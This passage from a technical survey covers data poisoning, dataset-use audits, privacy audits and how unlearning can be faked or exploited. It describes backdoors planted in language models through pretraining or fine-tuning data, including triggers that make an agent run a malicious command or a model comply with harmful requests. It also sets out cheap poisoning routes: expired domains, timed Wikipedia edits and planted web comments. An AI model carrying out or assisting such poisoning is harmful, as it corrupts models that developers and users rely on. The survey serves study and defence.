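| CIFAR-100 | Two versions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Radioactive data | 5 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| TinyImageNet | Two versions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| TinyImageNet | Radioactive data | 8 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

Radioactive data did badly on CIFAR-10, although it had worked on ImageNet with 1% of the images marked. The number of classes probably explains much of this, because the test combines evidence from 1,000 classes on ImageNet and from ten on CIFAR-10. When the owner didn't know the labels and used one mark for every class, the test detected at most 2 of 20 models. The two-version audit raised no false alarms in 20 trials on models not trained on the data. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the audit cost between a few dollars and roughly a hundred.

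The most effective countermeasures reduced memorisation. On CIFAR-100, adding noise to the gradients, as in differentially private training, cut the detections from 20 to 2, but accuracy fell from 74.29% to 64.11%. Stopping after 20 of the 80 epochs cut them to 3, with an accuracy of 67.10%. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) describes AcidWash, a method for cleaning marked data that reduces detection while keeping the model useful, so a developer may not have to give up as much accuracy. Failing to detect a mark is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not train on the data.

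Like the Gaussian noise test, the audit detects only dependence on fine detail, so it would miss a model that trained on an unmarked copy of the same photograph. It also gives evidence only about the whole set, because a single comparison is right half the time by chance. A follow-up, *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2025), extended the approach to individual images and applied it to two approximate unlearning methods. Neither method removed the images' influence from classifiers or from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, even at a 10.33% loss of utility. This agrees with what Pawelczyk and colleagues found using noise.

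Some marking methods control false alarms less well. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) criticises an earlier test that compares how far two visible marks shift a model's prediction. Even if neither mark was in the training data, one will usually cause a larger shift, and the tester has no threshold to adjust for a low false-alarm rate. *SpectralCanary* (2026), which marks pictures to detect their use in training image generators, trains one model on marked data and one on clean data in each setting. One of its tests compares 30 scores from the suspect model with 300 from that clean model. Two models trained on clean data can also differ, so a statistically significant difference doesn't by itself show that the marks caused it.

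### Planted text

An owner can mark text by publishing one of two paraphrases. Huang, Gong and Reiter marked 1,000 of 10,000 sentences this way and fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on the whole set. They used the model's loss as the membership score and repeated the experiment on three datasets. The audit detected nothing in 20 trials on the original model and succeeded in all 20 trials after one epoch of fine-tuning.

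*RepoMark* (2025) applies this kind of audit to program code, where the owner can write several variants of a file that do the same thing and pick one at random. More variants can make each file more informative, because a model that never saw the chosen variant will rank it first only 10% of the time if there are ten variants, compared with 50% if there are two.

Another approach puts a statistical pattern into the text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tests this on instructions and answers written by a version of Llama 2. At each position, a secret key and the preceding two tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and the generator raises the scores of green tokens by 3, which would lift a combined probability of 25% to 87%. A second model trained on such text picks up a slight preference for the same tokens. The tester then counts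 green tokens in contexts that count as new under the key. In 1,000 tokens from an independent model, about 250 should be green, give or take 14, so 300 would be strong evidence of training on watermarked text. The experiments varied the share of watermarked text in the training data from 0% to 100% and found that the preference does carry over to the second model.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2026) hides pairs of invisible sequences, a cue and a reply, in documents. The owner later gives the model the cue and looks for the reply. The test works with ordinary access to a chatbot, and its false-alarm rate has a known upper limit. A developer who removes the sequences can prevent detection, but can't make the audit flag a model that never trained on the documents.

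These probes measure different things. A preference for green tokens is a habit learned from many texts and need not depend on any one of them. A correct reply to a random cue is close to verbatim recall, because the model is unlikely to have learned the pairing anywhere else. However, a strange sequence that recurs in many documents may be much easier to memorise than an ordinary paragraph, so recalling it is weak evidence of how much of the surrounding text the model could reproduce.

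### Poisons as privacy audits

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on the privacy parameter ε, and a privacy audit gives a lower limit by experiment. As with the noise test, that lower limit is ln(TPR/FPR), apart from statistical error. If it exceeds the proved upper limit, the proof or the code must contain a mistake.

Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to such an audit because differential privacy has to hold even for the worst possible sample. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) therefore designed poisons to affect the model as much as possible, and tested whether they could tell from the trained model that the poisons had been included. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) extended these audits beyond small neural networks. But estimating the two rates directly takes hundreds of training runs.

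Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced this to one. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training set. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and may abstain on the rest. If training is ε-differentially private, no guess can be right with a probability above

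e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for ε = 1. If the auditor makes r guesses, then with a probability of at least 1 − β the number of correct ones stays below

r · e^ε / (e^ε + 1) + √(½ · r · ln(1/β))

Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 700 right. At 95% confidence β is 0.05, and the square root is 38.7. The calculation then runs backwards:

- Subtract the allowance for luck: 700 − 38.7 = 661.3, or 66.1% of the guesses.
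- Find the ε that would permit this rate: ln(0.6613/0.3387) ≈ 0.67.

So ε is at least 0.67, and a claim of 0.5 would be false. Using the exact binomial distribution raises this bound slightly, to 0.73. Abstaining can raise it further. If the auditor had decided beforehand to guess only on the 100 clearest canaries and got 95 right, the formula that gave 0.67 would give 1.57. These calculations leave out δ, a small extra probability of failure that many privacy guarantees allow.

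This argument depends on the independent coin tosses. Under the earlier bound on poisoning, k poisons can multiply a probability by up to e^(kε), which for hundreds of canaries would allow almost any result. Steinke and colleagues prove that if the auditor tosses a separate coin to decide whether to include each canary, one run with many canaries is essentially as informative as many runs with one canary each.

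The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a proved limit of ε ≤ 4. With access to the weights throughout training, the audit established ε ≥ 1.8. Under the proved limit, someone guessing whether an example was in the training data could be right up to 98% of the time, and the audit shows that the true limit is at least 86%. The gap could mean that the proved limit is higher than necessary or that better canaries would raise the audit's estimate. Adding the canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

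*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits models that have already been trained, when it is too late to decide by coin toss which samples to include. Members and non-members may then differ for reasons unrelated to training, for instance because the non-members are more recent, and a guesser could use those differences to tell them apart. The method therefore estimates how likely each sample was to be a member given its content alone, and discounts correct guesses that this estimate already explains. The conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate, and a third party can challenge the audit by building a better one. In the one-run audit, the coin tosses guarantee the conclusion.

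A high lower bound proves that training leaks information about some samples, but the auditor chose or built those samples, called canaries, to be easy to detect. Training may leak far less about typical photographs. A low bound does not prove that training leaks little, because a stronger test might detect more.

### Poisons that increase other people's exposure

Planted samples can also change how much a model leaks about the rest of its training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr et al., 2022) studied an attacker who can add poisoned samples and wants to know whether somebody else's sample is in the training set. One of the attacks adds copies of that sample with a wrong label. If the genuine sample is absent, the model learns the wrong label from the copies, but if it is present, the genuine sample pulls the prediction back towards the correct label.

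This helps the attacker by raising the chosen sample's Feldman score. Suppose a model labels an ordinary picture correctly in 99% of runs with the picture in the training set and in 98% without it. The score is the difference, 0.01. If the poisons reduce these rates to 70% and 20%, the score rises to 0.5, because the model's label for the unchanged picture now depends much more on whether the picture was in the training set. In the experiments, poisoning less than 0.1% of the training set made inference attacks on chosen samples 10 to 100 times more effective.

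Canaries planted by an auditor can have the same side effect. Mislabelled canaries that resemble real samples could make a model memorise those samples more strongly, and the audit would then overstate how much the model leaks without the canaries. Small marks with correct labels seem much less likely to do this, although heavy Gaussian noise may turn an ordinary picture into an outlier that the network has to memorise. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its limit on leakage holds for every training set, including a poisoned one.

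### Auditing unlearning methods

Membership tests provide only weak evidence of unlearning. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, point out that these tests are trained to separate training samples (members) from samples the model has never seen (non-members), and that unlearned samples may resemble neither. For example, gradient ascent can raise the loss on a sample far above that of a non-member. They propose estimating how far the features of unlearned samples have moved from those of members towards those of non-members. However, their formula treats the unlearned samples as a mixture of the two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they may resemble neither. On text, *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that a more rigorous membership test still detects unlearned passages with very high confidence.

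In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, adapted the one-run privacy audit to unlearning. Their target is the ε in an unlearning guarantee. For most methods on CIFAR-100, each run of the audit worked like this:

1. Choose half of 4,500 candidate images at random and train on them together with the retain set.
2. Unlearn exactly that half.
3. Guess from the unlearned model, for the 3,000 clearest candidates, which ones it had trained on.

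After perfect unlearning, the model would hold no information about the choice, so about 1,500 guesses would be right. The auditor used 50 runs to learn what the scores look like and 10 more for the test. This takes far too much computation for a regulator checking one deployed model, but it can expose an unlearning method that doesn't work.

The table gives the lower bounds on ε for three methods. The separate-class forget set came from mostly different classes than the retain set.

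| Method | Random forget set | Separate-class forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Update based on the Hessian | 142.5 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 |
| Training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 |

A fourth method, which alternates ascent and descent, had bounds between 0 and 66 on the separate-class set, depending on how often it took an ascent step. The proof for the Hessian-based method assumes a convex loss, but the network's loss isn't convex. On a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the bounds for all four methods were much lower, from 0.17 to about 16.

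The bound on ε covers the whole forget set of about 2,250 images, so a value of 80, spread evenly, comes to less than 0.04 per image. A guarantee with an ε of 80 would be worthless, because it would allow probabilities to differ by a factor of e⁸⁰, but a model can fail this audit badly while depending only slightly on each image. This matches the noise test, where single poisons were hard to identify and the full set was easy.

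The audit gave very small bounds for two methods whose proofs apply to deep networks. One of them, model clipping, limits the size of the weights and adds noise during unlearning. Its bound stayed near zero even at settings where the proved guarantee was only ε ≤ 100,000. A guarantee that weak allows almost any result, so it can't explain the low bound. Either the method unlearns far better than anyone has proved, or the audit was too weak to detect what remained.

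The audit's design makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. For model clipping, Sarmasarkar and colleagues grouped the candidates into six batches of 750, because smaller batches gave too faint a signal. There are only 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so even if the auditor had identified the right choice in all 100 runs, their formula would have given a bound of at most about 3.2. Part of the contrast between "near zero" and "above 80" therefore comes from the set-up, although the measured bounds were also well below 3.2. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also examined the audit's weakness on simple convex problems, where the bounds came closer to the guarantees but levelled off at around 10, even with 200,000 test points.

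### Providers who fake the evidence

A company has reasons to skip unlearning. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, note that unlearning lowers accuracy and that outsiders can't see whether it took place. They name Everalbum and Clearview AI as companies that kept personal data after explicit deletion requests. In their model of enforcement, an auditor runs several independent tests and declares a violation if the company fails any of them. With ten tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an honest company would have a 40% chance of being declared in violation.

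Users can try to check for themselves whether a provider has removed their data's influence. In Athena, a scheme that Sommer and colleagues published in 2022, users plant a private backdoor in their data, request deletion, and then test whether the trigger still works. With ten classes, a trigger the model has not learned should produce the chosen label about 10% of the time. If it produces that label for 20 pictures out of 30, the model almost certainly still depends on the poisoned data. But Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues showing that a dishonest provider can get around such checks. A provider might do this with Potion, an unlearning method that can largely disable a patch backdoor in seconds by shrinking a small set of weights, but does not ensure that the rest of the user's data loses its influence.

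Evidence of unlearning is even easier to arrange when the provider computes it. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) call a language model's unlearning auditable if the provider can show that the forgotten text has become less likely relative to the original model, while other text has not. Where a method fails this standard, they train the model further to widen this gap in likelihood, until forgotten answers are on average about 400 times less likely per token. The deployed system still uses the original model, which has unlearned nothing, to draft each answer. It rejects drafts for which the gap is too large, so users may no longer see the deleted content.

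In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), Zhou, Zhu and Liu tested how easily a provider can fake unlearning and still pass checks that rely on a model's outputs. To fake the deletion of single samples, the provider leaves the model unchanged and keeps a list of those samples. When a query matches one, the system returns the probabilities for an unseen picture of the same class. To fake the deletion of a whole class, the provider retrains only the last layer, so that predictions for that class become nearly uniform. The researchers ran three checks on these fakes, based on accuracy, membership inference and the difference between outputs before and after unlearning. On average, the fakes passed 97.7% of the time for samples and 97.0% for classes.

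The fake for single samples works only on exact matches. An auditor could send randomly cropped pictures instead, as Huang, Gong and Reiter did to get past a filter for paired queries, but the provider could respond by loosening the matching. A list like this would not defeat the Gaussian noise test if the tester had the real weights, because the tester computes the gradients directly.

Zhou and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. Their method passes the forgotten samples through the original and the unlearned model and compares the internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. It measures four changes:

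- which units respond most strongly to a sample,
- how far its representation has moved,
- whether its nearest neighbours are still the same,
- how closely it still fits in with samples of its class.

At least two of these must change clearly more for the forgotten samples than for comparable retained ones. The method rejected 99.5% of the class fakes and 99.8% of the sample fakes. Across six unlearning methods, it accepted 98.9% of genuine runs for classes and 94.9% for samples.

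However, "genuine" here means only that the provider ran an unlearning method. The six methods include SCRUB and SSD, which left a detectable trace of the noise in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a model after removing only three quarters of the samples in a request, their method still accepted the result 64.7% of the time. Their method can show that a provider changed the model in response to a request, but it can't show that the model no longer depends on the data. It also assumes that the representations come from the model under inspection, and it doesn't check which model customers use, so a provider could submit a properly unlearned model and go on serving the original.

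## Measurements of how poisoned data could enter real training sets

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves. An outside attacker needs a way to get enough of them in, and usually knows little about how the victim will train the model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could get data into ten widely used image collections and into Wikipedia.

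### Web addresses that change hands

Large image collections are expensive to store and may contain copyrighted or private pictures, so their maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses, with a caption or label for each. Users download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years later. If a website's owner lets the domain name lapse, anyone can register it and serve different pictures from the listed addresses, but they cannot change the captions, which are part of the list. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different versions of the dataset.

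In 2022, expired domains held between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in ten such datasets, and the share was generally higher in older ones. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% to 0.61% of the images, depending on the dataset. In LAION-400M, a collection of 408 million captioned images, control of 0.01% (about 41,000 images) would have cost no more than $60 a year. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

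Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, and found none.

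They then used a local copy of LAION-400M to test whether poisoning such a small share could affect a model. They picked images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains cost at most $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second test, the poisoned images made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

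The proposed fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The download program can then discard pictures whose hashes don't match. Six of the ten datasets have since added hashes, and Carlini and colleagues built an optional check into the most popular download program. But MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released in 2023 after the first version of the study, had no hashes.

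The check also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the others had probably just changed size or format. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a picture that passes it.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

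Developers usually take Wikipedia's text from official copies, which the English edition produces twice a month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the program copies an article before they fix it, the false version stays in that copy permanently. The program visits articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. About a third of reversions took more than an hour. The researchers estimated, without making any edits, that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the English copy. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

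The 6.5% figure in "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" is the success rate of a single malicious edit to Wikipedia. The paper describes it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but poisoning that share would require vandalising every article, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before that.

Two changes would make the timing harder to exploit. If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, a randomly timed edit that editors reverted within the average 2.5 hours would miss the copy about 90% of the time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change helps with Common Crawl, a public archive of pages from across the web, because most websites have no editors who check for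 damage.

### Comments, uploads and shared datasets

Common Crawl supplies most of the text in open training sets for language models, and many of its pages include reader comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach the final training set. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 archived pages, replaced the real comments with poisoned text in their own copies of the pages, and ran them through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. The table shows what share passes each stage.

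| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The filters evaluate whole pages and are not designed to detect poisons. Of the pages that reached them, 5.5% passed with planted comments and 7.2% passed with the original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant. The overall estimate may be too high, because they treated every page with comments as open to the attacker and did not test spam filters or moderation on live websites.

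Advertisements also place outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they failed completely as a way to insert poisoned text, because browsers load them separately and they don't appear in the text that Common Crawl stores. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test of this, about two thirds of planted false claims survived, but meaningless strings did not. The most direct defence would be to strip comments from pages before training.

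Any user can legitimately contribute data to a company that trains on uploads, or to a shared database such as the malware collections in NIST's example. Developers also fine-tune models on data from third parties. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) lists public instruction sets, crowd workers and conversations with users as sources. These datasets are far smaller than a web crawl, so they are easier to inspect, but less training follows that could weaken a backdoor.

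### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The other half, which were all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

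The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

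The experiments used only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the threshold may not be exactly constant. A threshold that rose from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest would have given the same results. The course of training is better evidence for a constant threshold. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage in models of all sizes, when they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

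A likely reason is that clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them does little to counteract the poisons. In contrast, gradient-cancelling poisons have to outweigh the effect of thousands of clean samples, and Nightshade's poisons have to outweigh the effect of clean pictures of the same concept.

Souly and colleagues also continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, using poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training. The attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

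The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but note that it is less well studied how practical this would be.

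At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments, but an attacker can see this in advance and skip those pages, so they would need to post closer to 6,300 comments. However, rewriting removes text like the gibberish in these poisons.

### Image poisons as counts

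Researchers usually report image poisons as a fraction of the training set. Converted to counts, the numbers vary much less:

| Experiment | Size of training set | Poisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 500 | 1% |
| Gradient matching on ImageNet | about 1.3 million images | about 600 | 0.05% |
| Replaced images in LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues | 408 million images | 1,000 | 0.00025% |
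| Gibberish backdoor, largest model, Souly and colleagues | 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens |

The table shows that an attack that needs to poison 1% of a small research dataset may need to poison far less than 1% of a large one. It doesn't prove that images follow the same rule as text, because the attacks, models and success rates differ. Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests with training sets of different sizes also showed no common trend.

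### Later results on number, behaviour and size

Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command.

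The backdoor survived the clean training when 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, were poisoned. Hu and colleagues gave the largest model 32 tries at each test prompt. The model issued the command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts when the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. The rate for the rare string fell to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, in a single training run.

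This experiment used ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed, and the effect was far weaker. Its documents were shorter, however, so the total amount of text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens compared with their 420,000. Either the more complicated behaviour or the clean training afterwards could explain the weaker effect, because the experiment changed both. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple backdoor before any further training, and other behaviours may need many more poisoned documents.

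The studies also disagree about model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning. Their poisons made up 0.1% of the training tokens and favoured one brand over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, a poisoned model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, a difference that may be noise. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. The kind of poison could explain the conflict. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may correct a general preference, because the preference affects answers to ordinary questions, but clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Nobody has tested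 both kinds of poison on the same models.

An attack's success depends heavily on which poisons the attacker uses, even when their number is fixed. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with three different backdoors and compared poison sets of the same size from the same pool. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Influence scores predicted the strongest sets poorly because they rate each sample separately and don't account for the possibility that two strong samples duplicate each other's effect. Using a predictor trained on the results of a few hundred fine-tuning runs, they found sets with success rates 30 percentage points higher on average. Researchers who pick poisons at random may therefore underestimate what a well-resourced attacker could achieve.

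Damage to a model's overall quality does depend on the poison fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poison fraction and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. If the loss is smooth, a should be 2, because the poisons shift the weights in proportion to ε, and near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme samples in the data are responsible. They show this in a regression model where the probability of a value above t falls as t to the power −q and training clips extreme values at the best level. The exponent is then q/(q + 2) if the data grow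 in step with the number of weights, and 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful. For q = 3 these are 0.6 and about 1.33.

In each case, more clean data reduces the damage. With an exponent of 1.33, diluting the poisoned data tenfold reduces the damage by a factor of about 21. The same dilution had little effect on the gibberish backdoor.

### When a perturbation has to be small

A pixel value can be shifted by 8 steps, but changing a word means replacing it with another word, and a reader can see the difference. Someone who poisons text therefore relies on hiding a small number of poisoned samples among billions of other documents, instead of on making a small perturbation to each sample.

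Image poisons don't always need small perturbations either. Carlini and colleagues point out that stealth matters for carefully checked datasets but much less for uncurated ones. A dataset of 408 million pictures is too large for anyone to check one by one. In their own test, they replaced the images instead of perturbing them. Small perturbations are necessary when a person assigns the labels, as in most clean-label attacks, or when the picture has to remain useful to viewers, as with an artist's work.

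A cryptographic hash detects even a one-step change in one pixel, so making the perturbation smaller does not help an attacker evade it. A perceptual hash, or a check that captions match their pictures, may miss such a change. For text, the counterpart of a faint perturbation is natural writing, because the filters that Graf and colleagues tested favour normal language. The strongest poisons in Hu and colleagues' study were ordinary-looking prose, which gives such filters little to detect.

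### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs to know more about the victim's training for some of the four aims of poisoning than for others. The last column of the table is partly inference, because published tests of image poisons cover random crops and flips much better than compression.

| Aim | Knowledge needed | If the victim's network is unknown | After resizing or compression |
|---|---|---|---|
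| Targeted | The target input and a similar model | Much weaker, unless the attacker makes the poisons with several networks | Can survive crops and flips if the attacker prepares for them; compression probably weakens it |
| Indiscriminate | None for random corruption; data and a similar model for crafted poisons | Random corruption still works, but takes a large share of the data | Gross corruption survives; fine noise may not |
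| Backdoor | A trigger that can appear in later inputs | Often still works | A phrase or a visible patch should survive; a faint pattern may not |
| Gaussian | The exact noise and the label, and later the model's gradients | No effect on making the poisons | Removes or alters part of the noise |

Backdoors are the most practical poisoning attack for an outsider. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study did not know the model's architecture, tokenizer or conversation format, and could only add documents. Targeted image poisons require much more information, because the attacker has to predict the gradients of a network that has not been trained yet.

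Gaussian poisoning, as Pawelczyk and colleagues define it, requires little knowledge to carry out, but testing for it afterwards requires much more, including how the developer processed the data. If the developer shrinks the pictures, the recorded noise no longer matches the noise in the training data. Resizing is usually a linear operation, so a tester who knows the resizing method can apply it to the noise record as well. Compression is not linear, and its effect on the noise depends on the picture. Developers who test their own models can avoid both problems by adding the noise after all other processing.

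### Poisons that take effect after a deletion

An attacker can also exploit people's right to have their data deleted. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes a social media platform that screens pictures with a classifier. An attacker wants the classifier to let through a compromising picture of a politician, but not until just before an election. An ordinary poison would take effect as soon as the platform deployed the model, and somebody might notice.

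The attacker therefore contributes a second set of altered pictures, which Di and colleagues call camouflage. The poisons push the prediction for the target picture towards the wrong label, and the camouflage pushes it back by about the same amount. Suppose a clean model scores the correct label 2 points above the wrong one, the poisons lower this margin by 3, and the camouflage raises it by 3. The margin stays at 2, so the model looks normal. When the attacker has the camouflage deleted, the margin falls to −1 and the model gives the wrong label.

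Di and colleagues made both the poison and camouflage sets by gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, they used 300 pictures for each set, altered by at most 16/255. When the poisons worked, the camouflage hid them in at least 70% of trials for four types of network and in about 30% for two others. Each setting had at most ten trials. The attacker needs gradients from a similar trained model. Di and colleagues report that the attack also works against other networks and after data augmentation.

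The attack relies on unlearning to remove the influence of the camouflage samples, which suppress the poisons' effect. Retraining from scratch without those samples does this, but an approximate method that leaves much of their influence in place might fail to activate the poisons. This is plausible, since several methods hardly reduced the effect of gradient-matching poisons in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. However, Di and colleagues found that their attack also succeeded against one approximate method.

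Later attacks extend the idea to backdoors. In *ReVeil* (2025), any user who contributes data and later requests its deletion can restore a hidden backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) does this without false labels. In its control experiment without the camouflage, the backdoor was already active before any unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) needs no camouflage, because the attacker requests the deletion of clean samples, which contain nothing for a filter to flag. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), the attacker instead requests deletion to weaken or remove a backdoor after using it, which destroys the evidence.

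A developer can check for a delayed attack by retesting the model after each deletion, but ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss a targeted attack.

### Poisons that make deletion expensive

An attacker may also want to waste the developer's computation. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked a 2020 unlearning method for linear models that comes with a formal guarantee. It handles most deletions with a single update based on influence functions, which is about 1,000 times faster than retraining. Each update is slightly inaccurate, so the method keeps an upper limit β on the accumulated error. A deletion that shifts the weights by Δθ increases it:

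β ← β + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

Here X contains the remaining inputs, and γ depends on how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. When β exceeds a threshold, the method retrains from scratch and resets β to zero. The threshold depends on how much noise the developer added during training, since that noise has to hide the error.

The attacker alters training inputs so that deleting them will shift the weights as far as possible, then requests their deletion one by one. The shift appears twice in the product, so doubling it makes β grow four times as fast. Marchant and colleagues counted how many deletions the method could handle before it had to retrain:

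| Data | Without attack | With attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.15 | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74.1% |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 | 67.5% |
| Motion-sensor readings | 42.2 | 8.95 | 78.8% |

If a fast update takes one unit of computation and retraining takes 1,000, the average deletion for the digits 3 and 8 takes about 8.5 units without the attack and 110 with it, or 13 times as much. The model's accuracy hardly changes, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

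The attacker doesn't need the real training data. With substitute data from the same source, the method handled 19.0 deletions between retrainings on the ten-digit task, compared with 18.5 when the attacker had the real data. Small perturbations are less effective but still shorten the interval between retrainings. In a test on the digits 3 and 8, changing each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range reduced the interval from 131 deletions to 82, and a limit of 10% reduced it to 49.

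Penalising large weights more strongly can make the model less sensitive to individual samples. On the two-digit task, a penalty ten times as strong raised the interval under attack from about 8 deletions to 512, but lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%. Poisoning cannot cause this slowdown in unlearning methods that always perform a fixed number of steps, but Marchant and colleagues warn that it might cause them to leave the deletion incomplete.

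## Surveys of practitioners and reported cases

Outsiders can get poisoned data into real training sets, but it is much less clear how often this has harmed a model. A search of research papers, incident catalogues and news reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of imperceptible changes to training data harming a model in everyday use. The search also found cruder poisoning, and several cases reported as poisoning in which nobody had touched the training data.

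### What practitioners report

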